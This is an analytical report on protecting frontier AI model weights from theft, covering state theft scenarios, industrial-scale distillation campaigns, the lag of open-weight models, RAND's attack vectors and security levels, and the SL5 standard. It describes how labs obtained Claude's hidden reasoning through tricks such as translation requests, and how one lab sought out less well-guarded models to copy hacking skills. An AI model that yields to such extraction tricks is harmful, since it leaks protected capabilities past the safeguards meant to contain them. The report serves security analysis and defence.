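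Since then the team, now called the AI Futures Project, has revised the scenario's dates more than its account of the theft. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate the theft would slip by roughly a year, to early 2028. FutureSearch, a forecasting group that had studied the team's models, reported that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts later during 2025 and earlier again in the first months of 2026. A critic who writes as titotal found faults in the timing model, and Lifland told AXRP that he accepted some of them. None of this is much evidence about whether China would steal a model or what would happen if it did.

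Lifland's other change of mind bears more directly on the theft. The scenario has one American company well ahead of the others, but he now thinks it more likely that several will be close together. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a variant of the scenario by Steven Veld, describes such a world. OpenBrain is about a month ahead of its American competitors when DeepCent, more than six months behind, steals Agent-2 and prepares to release it under a new name. The theft transforms China's position, but it takes away much less of OpenBrain's time for safety work than in the original scenario, because competition from the other American companies had already left OpenBrain with hardly any.

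The likelihood of such a theft is a matter of judgement. The team also runs role-playing exercises based on the scenario. These begin just after China has stolen a model because, as the team explains on the AI 2027 website, no AI company's security is likely to become good enough to stop China in the near future. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the scenario's security supplement, reports an anonymous poll of security professionals at AI security workshops, who largely agreed that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030. People who attend such workshops probably worry more about theft than their colleagues do, but they also know more about it than most.

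### A pause that nobody can rely on

If governments agree to stop training more powerful models, a rival could still steal the best existing one and keep developing it in secret. The pause would then hold back only the countries that keep to it, and a government that expects this may refuse to sign. 80,000 Hours argues that a treaty or negotiated pause is very difficult unless countries can secure their AI systems and check one another's compliance. Checking compliance is a separate technical problem.

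Theft can undermine an agreement to slow AI development only if countries could otherwise reach one, and politics may prevent that. JD Vance, the US Vice President, has asked whether China would also pause if America did. *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* quotes him as evidence that an arms race story is a poor way to persuade people like him to slow down. The same worry came up in September 2026, when President Trump announced a new agency, AI Force, after industry leaders had spoken of a need to slow down. Lee (2026) noted in *Dark models* that opponents of a voluntary slowdown feared its effect on competition with China.

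Perfect security wouldn't solve this problem, because China could keep training its own models. In *AI 2027*, China approaches the United States about a treaty without success, because the US would rather try to extend its lead.

The team has since described an agreement that it thinks could work. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which the team presents as a recommendation and not a prediction, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI much better than the best people at every intellectual task) from 2030 to 2040. The governments would do this through a verified deal that bans runaway self-improvement, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo.

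AI Futures Project gives a secret project less than a 10% chance of winning under this plan, since it would have to both stay hidden and progress fast enough. One reader objected that China might gain from signing and cheating even if its secret project failed, because the deal would slow America down. That is a fair point about any country that starts out behind. Both sides would also have a reason to guard their model weights during a pause, because a secret project that started with the other side's best model would have much less progress to make.

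### A thief with fewer chips

The main objection to these arguments is that a thief who steals a model's weights still needs chips to use them. A thief with few chips can run only a few copies of the model, and can't carry out the experiments and training runs needed to develop the next one. About twenty chips are enough to run a model like Kimi K3, but training a frontier model can take tens of thousands.

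The objection is a good one when applied to racing, and AI 2027 already allows for it. In August 2027, DeepCent has 10% of the world's AI computing power and OpenBrain has 20%. Mainly because of this difference, DeepCent advances at half OpenBrain's pace even with the stolen model. DeepCent is two months behind, but at that pace it would need about four months to reach OpenBrain's current level, so the gap is less alarming than it sounds. The committee could have paused for longer than it seems to have thought, as long as DeepCent didn't speed up.

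The invented example changes in the same way. Suppose the developer needs six months to build the next model and the rival, which has fewer chips, needs twelve. The developer, unaware of the theft, completes its three months of testing and finishes the next model in month 9. The rival starts in month 2 and finishes in month 14. Without the theft it would have finished in month 18, so it has gained four months but still finishes five months after the developer. To finish first, it would have to build the model at more than 86% of the developer's speed.

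The objection weakens if AI makes development much faster. If the next model took the developer only one month, a rival working at half the speed would need two, and both would finish in month 4. A head start matters more when each model takes less time to build. The developer would then pull ahead over later models, unless the first had already given someone a decisive advantage. But if the developer didn't know how slow the rival was, it might still cut its testing out of fear.

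The objection is weak when applied to misuse. Someone who wants help with one weapon, or wants to break into one important system, may need only a few copies. In the scenario, OpenBrain runs 250,000 copies of its best model on 6% of its chips in June 2027. A thief with a hundredth as many chips could run 2,500 copies on the same share of them. Having fewer chips would limit how many targets a hacker could attack at once, and defenders with more chips could look for flaws faster, but a shortage of chips would do little to stop a single biological attack.

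A less careful developer falls somewhere in between. Having fewer chips delays when it builds something it can't control, but doesn't prevent it. The delay helps if others use it to build defences or to persuade that developer to be more careful.

A rival's shortage of chips also protects a pause, but only for a limited time. If the leader stops completely, a rival that is two months behind and works at a tenth of the leader's old pace will catch up in twenty months. If the rival steals the leader's best model, it catches up immediately, and any further progress puts it ahead.

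## Copying a model's abilities without stealing its weights

A developer that can't steal a rival's weights can still copy much of what the rival's model can do. It can train its own model on the answers the rival's model gives customers, or learn the methods from people who know them. Anyone without the money for either can wait for a company to publish an open-weight model that is about as good. If these routes work well, guarding weights only delays the spread of a model's abilities, and the work is worth only as much as that delay, which might be very little.

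### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a new model, called the student, on the outputs of an existing one, called the teacher. The developer sends the teacher many questions and tasks, saves the replies, and adjusts the student's weights until the student tends to reply the same way. The developer never sees the teacher's weights, and the two models can differ in size and architecture.

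Companies routinely distil their own models. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) gave the example of Gemini Flash, a series of faster, cheaper models that Google distils from its larger Gemini models. Academics also distil companies' models for research, which people in the field largely accept. The dispute is about developers who distil another company's models secretly and on a huge scale, against the owner's terms, to build a competing product.

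A model's reasoning is the most useful thing to copy. Recent models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and a student model learns more from these steps than from the answer alone. Anthropic therefore gives customers only a summary of the reasoning. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how Chinese labs obtained the full version, for example by asking Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into other languages. One lab sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different trick. Most failed, but the lab then used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

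Anthropic says a student model picks up general reasoning ability, which helps with subjects its training questions didn't cover. In the company's experiments, a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the copied exchanges contained little about either, and the original model's safeguards did not carry over. If that's right, distillation has some of the same dangers as theft, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in the conclusion and doesn't describe the experiments in enough detail for anyone to check them.

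Distillation still takes more work than stealing the weights. The developer needs a reasonably good model to start from, chips to train it, and a way to query the teacher. It also has to repeat the process whenever the teacher improves.

### The campaigns of 2026

In September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to the agencies' joint advisory, they had extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They got around American companies' regional restrictions partly through "transfer stations", grey-market services that pass requests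 on and hide who sent them.

Anthropic published more detailed figures the same month. It had found campaigns by seven Chinese labs since February and gave totals for five of them.

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | What the lab did, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Extracted reasoning to train its Qwen models |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | Passed its own customers' requests to Claude and saved some of the exchanges for training |
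| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Much the same as Moonshot |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Extracted reasoning and used Claude to clean it up |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replayed its customers' conversations through Claude |

These come to about 190 million exchanges. In February, Anthropic had counted 16 million across 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare. The periods differ and Anthropic may have become better at spotting campaigns, so the true growth is uncertain. Not every exchange became training data, since some were only answers to customers who thought they were using a Chinese model. But Anthropic says its own researchers got large gains from fewer exchanges than these labs collected.

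The agencies go further and call distillation the core of the six companies' AI development, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That inference is weak, because heavy use shows that the companies found distillation worthwhile but not how good their models would have been without it. Some details are also doubtful. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but neither was on the market by then.

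They also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was available for three days in June and then again from 1 July, and Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July. Unless Moonshot had some other access, it had less than three weeks to collect the data, so the data probably affected only the last stage of training.

China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless, said distillation was "a common practice" among AI companies everywhere, and threatened countermeasures, according to KLKN-TV's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. The Commerce Ministry had responded similarly in July, when American officials first accused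 Moonshot over K3. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that companies in both countries do it.

Whether the practice is legitimate makes little difference to the value of guarding weights. What matters is how good the copies are.

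### How good the copies are

Kimi K3 is the best test so far. In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured how well it could hack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two main results.

In the first test, the testers gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser and asked them to turn each into a working attack. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. K3 never achieved this, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In the second test, models tried to take over a simulated company network, which takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the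 attack in one of its ten attempts. The best American models reached between step 28 and step 29 on average. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards, so a thief with the weights could expect roughly the same scores. On this evidence, stealing a top American model in July would have given a hacker a much more capable model than downloading K3.

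The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's shortfall. This is plausible because a teacher that refuses to write attacks gives the student no examples to learn from. Anthropic reports that Z.ai tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which it thought were less well protected. Someone with Fable's weights could have trained the refusals out. But K3 may also trail because Moonshot had fewer chips or cared less about hacking, and nobody outside the company can separate these causes.

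In April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios made a similar point about distilled models in general. He wrote that foreign companies couldn't reproduce the full abilities of American models through distillation but could sell something similar more cheaply (Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026)).

### Stealing the methods instead

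Someone who learns how a developer trains its models can build comparable ones without copying their weights or their answers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's earlier work on weights to this problem, with the help of 20 experts. It cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival that acquired two years' worth of methods would need an eighth as many chips to reach the same level.

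Algorithmic insights are harder to guard than weights partly because they are kept in so many places. The same insight may exist in code, a design document, chat messages and several people's memories, and a thief needs to reach only one of these. The most valuable ideas are also not necessarily the hardest to steal. Participants in RAND's workshop thought that something as important as the attention mechanism, which is central to the design of today's language models, could leak in a conversation at a party.

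Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors, or ways of obtaining an insight, in nine categories, including exploiting software flaws, stealing passwords, recruiting or blackmailing staff, breaking into buildings and compromising suppliers. Most also threaten weights, but six apply only to insights, such as drawing an employee into talking or reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts thought that even an amateur with a few days and $1,000 could manage several of the 44, including using exposed passwords and exploiting former employees, because these depend mainly on the defender's mistakes.

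The RAND team then describes five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, each meant to stop one of the five classes of attacker that RAND uses for weights. ISL1 and ISL2 are mostly ordinary good practice. From ISL3 onwards, the main tool is compartmentalisation, which means dividing the research into formal compartments and letting people see only the ones they need. ISL4, which should stop most operations by leading states, adds computers with no connection to outside networks, limits on foreign travel and a duty to report personal relationships. At ISL5, nobody works on protected insights from home, staff may have to live on site, and nobody can belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

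That last rule would be especially hard on AI researchers, who often need to combine ideas from several areas. The experts generally agreed that the highest levels would be necessary against the strongest attackers and very costly, but they disagreed about whether the protection was worth it.

So a developer could keep its weights from a state and still lose its methods to that state. This weakens the case for guarding weights when the feared thief is a rival developer with plenty of chips and engineers, which could use stolen methods to improve every model it builds afterwards. It weakens the case much less when the thief wants to misuse a model right away. A terrorist group that can't train a large model would have little use for a training method, but it could use stolen weights as soon as it got them running. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make an exception for cheap techniques that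 improve a finished model, which a small group could apply to an open-weight one.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Anyone willing to wait can download an open-weight model instead of stealing a closed one, so the value of a theft depends partly on how soon open-weight models catch up. The most recent estimate is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka took each major open-weight model's score on a general index of ability and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several leading open-weight models since 2024 were two to six months behind when their weights were released.

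Epoch AI uses a different index and finds that open models have lagged state-of-the-art closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Its October 2025 estimate was three months (Edwards and Emberson, 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*).

By Raschka's measure, K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. Single tests can give a very different impression. K3 beat Fable 5 in one comparison of coding for websites, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described its launch as resetting the race overnight. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against judging the gap by one fixed set of tests, since every test belongs to a particular era of models. But they think K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's fortune.

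The lag is longer for hacking, which matters more for catastrophe than website design does. AISI found in the summer that the best open-weight model trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for earlier ones. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put a newer model six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's measure. The two estimates come from different tests, so the higher figure doesn't mean the gap has widened again.

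A reasonable current estimate is therefore three to four months for general ability and about six for hacking. Both figures start from the day a closed model goes on sale. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and a thief who breaks into a developer can take a model before its release. The time that a theft gains is roughly:

months gained = months the developer keeps the model private + months from release until an open-weight model matches it − the model's age in months when the thief gets it running

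Suppose a developer finishes a model that is very good at hacking, keeps it private for two months and then sells it, and an open-weight model catches up six months after that. A thief who gets the stolen model running on the day it is finished has an eight-month head start over people who wait for the open-weight model. A thief who takes six months has a two-month head start, and after eight months there is no reason to steal the model. Two months is a realistic private period, since about that long passed between Mythos Preview and Fable 5.

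### Whether a few months matter

A head start of eight months would be enough to repair many of the worst flaws that a model like Mythos can find. It would help much less against a danger that nobody knows how to reduce, because the world would be hardly better prepared at the end of it.

A lag of the same number of months also means a larger difference in ability when progress is faster. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by how long a person would take to do the tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, and puts open models about 4.4 months behind. For closed models, this task length doubles every 5.5 months, so the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open one can (2 to the power of 4.4/5.5). If faster AI research cut the doubling time to two months, the same lag would mean tasks 4.6 times as long. A thief would then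 gain far more by stealing the newest model than by waiting.

The lag might change, however, since open-weight developers would also have better AI to help them. Mozilla finds that the manageable length has been doubling faster for open models, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Epoch AI's two estimates suggest the opposite, and a developer that relies on distillation will find it easier to approach the model it copies than to overtake it.

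The sceptical argument also assumes that companies will keep publishing strong models, which they may not. According to Mozilla, the US government had considered and rejected a ban on open weights by September, but a frightening enough model could still lead the US or Chinese government to ban them. A company might also keep its best model for its own use. In either case, a theft would spread abilities that might otherwise have stayed with a few developers for years.

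Stealing the weights also makes the other ways of copying a model easier. Someone who has the weights can distil the model without paying the developer, who can't stop them by closing an account. They may also be able to work out some of the methods used to build the model by studying the weights, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note.

### Which models are still worth guarding

Distillation barely weakens the case for securing models that a developer hasn't released, because outsiders can't distil a model they can't query. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it never opened to the public. Unreleased models are also likely to be the most capable, and if AI comes to do most AI research, the systems doing it may stay inside the companies for a long time. Each partner given access to a restricted model adds some risk, because distillers already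 use access keys stolen from legitimate customers.

As a rough judgement, perhaps half the case for protecting a model's weights still holds when the model has just gone on sale with strong safeguards against hacking or biological misuse. Rivals can start distilling the model at once, but the safeguards seem to keep some of its most dangerous skills out of the copies, and open-weight models may need about six months to match those skills. Someone who stole the weights would get all of the model's skills immediately.

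Protecting a model's weights has hardly any value once an open-weight model has matched it. Its developer could reasonably protect them much less, unless they would reveal methods that rivals still don't have. But developers replace their models every few months, so a security team always has a new one to guard.

The value of guarding the weights also depends on whom the developer is trying to stop. Criminals and terrorists can't train a frontier model themselves, so guarding the weights closes their quickest route to the newest abilities. A rival developer with many chips can distil the released models and steal the methods as well, so guarding the weights alone would preserve only part of the leader's advantage. Preserving the rest would take people who can detect fraudulent accounts and keep research secret, which are different jobs from securing servers.

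## How weights could be stolen and what would stop a state

Protecting model weights lowers the risk of catastrophe only if it keeps out the thieves who could do the most with them, and states are the hardest to keep out. People who debate whether a developer could keep out a state mostly use terms from RAND's 2024 study of weight security. In it, RAND listed ways to steal a model, graded the attackers who might try them, and described a level of protection for each grade.

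### Thirty-eight routes to the file

RAND counted 38 attack vectors in nine categories. Fifteen of them, in four categories, are routine problems in computer security. An attacker might exploit a software flaw to run unauthorised code, obtain the passwords or keys of someone with access, or break the system that checks them. The attacker might also bypass that system if somebody configured it badly or left a less protected copy of the weights elsewhere.

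Another 18 routes lie at least partly outside ordinary computer security. Three concern eavesdropping, side channels and ways into networks that have no outside connection. Seven involve physical access, from getting into a server room to a military takeover of the site. Three go through suppliers of equipment, software or services, and five target people, for example through bribery, extortion or getting an agent hired. Beyond these 18, the remaining five routes exist only because the target is an AI model. They include flaws in machine-learning software and distillation, which RAND counts as a way of taking a model even though the attacker never obtains the weights.

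Few of these routes are speculative. RAND included most of them because it found evidence of real attacks. It included the others because most of the experts who commented thought they were new but likely, or because several experts testified to attacks that had never become public. A handful of the most advanced routes rest on such testimony, which outsiders can't check.

An attacker needs only one of these routes, so a developer that wrote flawless software could still lose its weights if an employee in debt agreed to steal them.

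### Which attackers can use which routes

RAND grades attack operations, rather than the organisations behind them, from OC1 to OC5 (OC means "operational capacity"). OC1 covers amateurs and hackers who attack at random. OC2 covers professionals who make a moderate or opportunistic effort. OC3 covers criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees, grouped because stopping any of them takes a similar investment. OC4 covers the standard operations of leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies, which the top states can run more than 100 times a year. OC5 covers the few operations that the most capable states give top priority. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares an OC5 operation to 1,000 people working for years, with up to $1 billion to spend and expertise years ahead of anything public.

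RAND then scored how feasible each route was for each grade, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Experts first gave their own estimates, then commented on draft scores in later rounds, and finally debated them at in-person workshops. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the routes. The published scores roughly represent the centre of opinion, not a calculated average. RAND rejected any claim that a route was infeasible for attackers known to have used it.

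A score is the chance that one operation could successfully use the route against an average technology company with only basic protection. An attack counted as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if getting them would take further steps. So a high score doesn't mean that the route would work against a developer that had prepared for it. But a state can try more than once, and ten independent attempts with a 10% chance each would have a 65% chance of at least one success.

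RAND assigned each defence to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for the route it protects against. If state agencies can use a route but criminals can't, the defence against it first appears at SL4. Eight of the 38 routes were like this, and a developer that had prepared only for criminals and insiders might have no defence against those eight.

The experts agreed fairly well about amateurs and criminals but much less about states, especially about side channels and how many zero-days a state has ready to use. Their disagreement is unsurprising, since most of the evidence is secret. Many national security specialists told RAND that the vast majority of the top-grade state attacks they knew of had never become public. If they are right, anyone who judges states by their publicly known attacks will underestimate them.

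The scores also date from 2024, when access to large numbers of zero-days distinguished state attackers from others. Claude Mythos has since found thousands in a few weeks, so that gap has probably narrowed, at least until defenders finish patching the vulnerabilities.

### The five security levels

Each security level is meant to stop most operations of the matching grade, and lists the measures that RAND and its experts thought were the minimum for doing so. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

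| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures | Cost to researchers' convenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, software updates, access logs | Slight: a few extra steps when logging in |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, encryption, guarded data centres, outside security reviews | Modest: no weights on laptops, strict rules for remote work |
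| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few people with access, interfaces that make copying hard, approval by more than one person | Noticeable: researchers can use the model but can't freely handle the file |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into hardware, integrity tests for staff | High: less software to choose from, no unauthorised devices, delays for review |
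| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely disconnected network, supervision of everyone, hardware and software only from extremely reliable sources | Very high: staff can't plug in outside equipment even to fix an urgent fault |

RAND didn't score inconvenience, so the last column is a judgement based on the measures. RAND did say that SL4 requires sacrificing significantly more productivity and convenience than the levels below it.

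RAND makes weaker claims for the higher levels. It says an SL1 system can "likely thwart" amateurs, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of the operations it would face. SL1 and SL2 consist mainly of good industry practice, applied without gaps. SL2 includes nothing specific about insiders, though RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. At SL3, the developer has to assume that the attacker is already inside or knows something the developer doesn't, so it reduces the number of people and programs that can access the weights. At SL4, it can no longer trust ordinary software or general-purpose hardware at the points that matter most.

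RAND also expects some defences to fail, so it asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had an even chance of getting through each layer, two layers would let through one attempt in four, and eight would let through one in 256. Real layers are rarely fully independent, since one corrupt administrator might get an attacker through several at once.

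The experts largely agreed on what belongs in SL1 and SL2, and argued over details of SL3. At higher levels, they disagreed most about measures that would harm productivity and collaboration among researchers. Some insisted that weights can't be safe unless access is cut to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Almost all of them favoured confidential computing, in which a processor keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected area. RAND thought this was feasible in the near term but not ready for everyday use as of mid-2024.

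### Slowing a theft from minutes to months

A limit on outgoing data is among the simplest defences against a state, because it exploits the one great disadvantage of weights to a thief, which is their size. Take a file as large as Kimi K3's weights, 1.56 terabytes, or 12.48 trillion bits. Over a data centre connection that carries 100 gigabits per second, the file could leave in about two minutes. Now suppose the only cable out of the room that holds the weights can carry one megabit per second:

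12.48 trillion bits ÷ 1 million bits per second = 12.48 million seconds ≈ 144 days

Stealing the weights would take nearly five months even if the thief used the whole connection, and this would be hard to miss because it would leave no capacity for the model's legitimate users. A thief who used only 1% of the capacity to avoid attention would need about 40 years. The delay is useful even if nobody notices the theft, because if the model was already on sale when the theft began, an open-weight model of about the same general ability would probably be available before the theft ended.

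A megabit per second carries roughly 20,000 words of text each second, enough for several thousand people to read the model's answers at once but far too little for a popular product. A service that sends 50 words a second to each of a million customers needs about 2.4 gigabits per second, and at that rate a thief could copy out the whole file of weights in 87 minutes. The developer could divide the service among 1,000 groups of chips, each with its own copy of the weights and its own limit of 2.4 megabits per second. A thief who broke into one group would then need 60 days, but one who broke into all of them could take a different piece from each and still finish in 87 minutes.

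This may explain the "heated debate" that RAND reports among its experts about such limits. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and not much of a burden on legitimate use, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The first view seems right for a model that a few thousand staff use internally, and the second is more plausible for one with millions of customers.

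The limit has to be in hardware, since an attacker who controls the servers could switch off a limit in software. Even a hardware limit doesn't protect a second copy of the weights in a less secure place, or stop someone from walking out with a drive. A thief who could compress the file to half its size would need 72 days instead of 144. The limit hardly affects the theft of algorithmic insights, because a 100-kilobyte description of a training method would get out in less than a second. Distillers need only the model's answers, which the limit is designed to let through. A limit on outgoing data also doesn't stop saboteurs, who want to get something in.

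### Buildings, chips and people for 2028

RAND recommends finishing one security level before spending heavily on the next, except on measures that take years. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that began work in March 2025, is concentrating on these slower measures. It wants frontier developers to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Its first draft of the standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, was published in March 2026 and drew on about 100 security engineers and specialists from AI developers, government and data centre companies.

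The draft starts from a network with no connection to the outside world. Inside it are smaller "weight enclaves", the only places where computers can read the weights directly. Each enclave occupies a single building and has a physical limit on outgoing data of the kind just described. Only code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed can run there, so experiments, including those that AI models write and run themselves, take place in confined environments elsewhere on the network.

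A model on this network can't serve customers over the internet. Thiergart and colleagues accept this because they are planning mainly for a developer close to fully automating its AI research, and they expect that by then a model's value will increasingly come from its use inside the company. The limit on data would also make it difficult to train one model across several sites, because that involves constantly exchanging large updates. They speculate that the sites might exchange updates once a day on encrypted drives.

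The buildings follow US intelligence agencies' rules for rooms where people handle secret material. These rooms have unbroken walls, floors and ceilings, shielding against stray radio signals, and pairs of interlocking doors that admit only authorised people. They have no wireless devices, and no windows unless safety codes require them. A company can't easily add all this to a data centre it has just finished, so the task force wants decisions now.

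Chips take even longer. The draft calls for AI chips that protect a model even if an attacker controls the rest of the computer. These chips would block the rest of the computer from accessing their memory and encrypt the data they send one another. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the computer's main processor for part of this protection, and makers of such chips don't promise that the chips will withstand physical attacks. Manufacturers decide on these features years before a chip goes on sale, so developers have to ask for them while the design can still change.

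The draft sorts staff jobs into five levels of sensitivity. Everyone fills in a private version of the form that the US government uses for security clearances. People in more sensitive jobs report foreign contacts, give notice of travel and accept restrictions on where they work afterwards. Those at the top level go through screening again every 13 months. Only they may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and they must always go in pairs. Keeping one pair in a room around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, which is more than eight full-time jobs before allowing for holidays.

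Published estimates of the total cost are hard to find. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* include a plan for a preliminary analysis of the costs and timelines of working under "extreme security practices", due in September 2026. The company reported in its October update that it had built test environments to measure lost productivity, but it gave no figures. A company's willingness to adopt SL5 probably depends on how much it would slow research, and without figures outsiders can't tell whether the slowdown would be a tenth or a half.

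Thiergart and colleagues say they don't yet know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help, or whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand an attack by a state. They also recommend that developers screen all incoming data for hidden attacks on the models, but say the best available methods don't work against sophisticated attackers.

Timing may be a bigger problem than any of these. In its safety roadmap, Anthropic calls it plausible that its AI systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. If that happens, the option of SL5 will arrive a year or two after the point the task force designed it for.

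### Can a company hold off a determined state?

RAND's experts disagreed about whether security measures could stop the most capable attackers. Some believed that SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others believed that no system could be a serious obstacle to a top-priority operation by a leading state. In 2024, RAND itself believed that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that no developer could use products already on the market to protect an internet-connected system from a capable and determined state.

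The doubters can point to many organisations that took security very seriously and were still breached. RAND's examples include several US intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft. The hackers who took Microsoft's source code in 2022 weren't working for a state. States also work on a scale that no company can match. The US Defense Department budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and the director of the FBI has implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers.

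Asking what an attack costs can also be misleading. A flaw in a web browser might cost $500,000 to find or buy, but a state that already has the flaw, along with the people and equipment to exploit it, pays very little to use it again. States have kept some methods secret for years or decades before anyone else discovered them, and a developer can't test its defences against a method it has never heard of.

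People are another weak point. In a talk for US policymakers and researchers, Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, listed reasons why developers couldn't simply copy the government's methods. Many of their technical staff are not US citizens, and some hold posts that nobody else could fill. Clearances take too long. Strict compartmentalisation would reduce productivity too much, and top engineers don't want to move to a data centre in the desert. Less than a year later, she and her colleagues proposed private vetting and remote offices built to the same standard as the data centres. This avoids some of these problems, but it is unclear whether the vetting would be good enough.

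Ladish replied in 2022 that such doubts were an untested hypothesis, and they still are, because no developer has built anything like SL5. Past breaches are also a less reliable guide than they seem. An intelligence agency has to protect millions of documents that thousands of people need to read, while a developer's weights are one enormous file that hardly anyone needs to read in full. The attackers who got into Iran's nuclear programme reached machines with no internet connection, but damaging equipment, as they set out to do, takes far less data than copying out a terabyte of weights.

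Security can also be worthwhile even if a state could eventually defeat it. A leading state can run a standard operation more than 100 times a year but a top-priority one only a few times. If a developer reached SL4, the state would have to use one of its few top-priority operations, with a greater risk of exposure, or wait. Thiergart made much the same argument in 2025, when she thought developers were about three years late but could still make attacks far more expensive. The argument weakens the more a state wants the model. If its leaders believed that a model could automate AI research, stealing the weights would surely be one of their top priorities.

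On this evidence, a company working alone could probably make theft much harder for a state but couldn't be confident of stopping a top-priority operation. There is a better case that it could do so with government help, a disconnected network and years of preparation, but that case relies on untested designs. RAND mostly assumes a foreign thief in its analysis, but it points out that the outlook is worse in a country whose own intelligence services use state power against domestic companies.

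### What Anthropic has promised

Of all the developers' public commitments, Anthropic's show this difficulty most clearly, because the company has rewritten them several times. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, originally tied each stage of AI capability to a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safety and security measures kept the risks acceptably low.

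That version also narrowed the range of insiders that ASL-3 security had to protect against. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. From May 2025 it excluded all sophisticated insiders, and any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic weakened this requirement in the same month that it first put ASL-3 safeguards into effect.

Anthropic gave its reasons in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). For biological and similar weapons, it was worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and thought a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft. It also argued that few employees could steal a model, so employees added little to the risk. The first argument is reasonable for the models of 2025, but the second is less convincing, because it takes only one employee to steal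 a model, and RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk.

Version 3.0, in February 2026, made a larger change by separating what Anthropic would do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic (2026) said that the strong protections in its earlier policy "might prove outright impossible to implement without collective action", and cited RAND's conclusion that SL5 wasn't currently possible. It could instead have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

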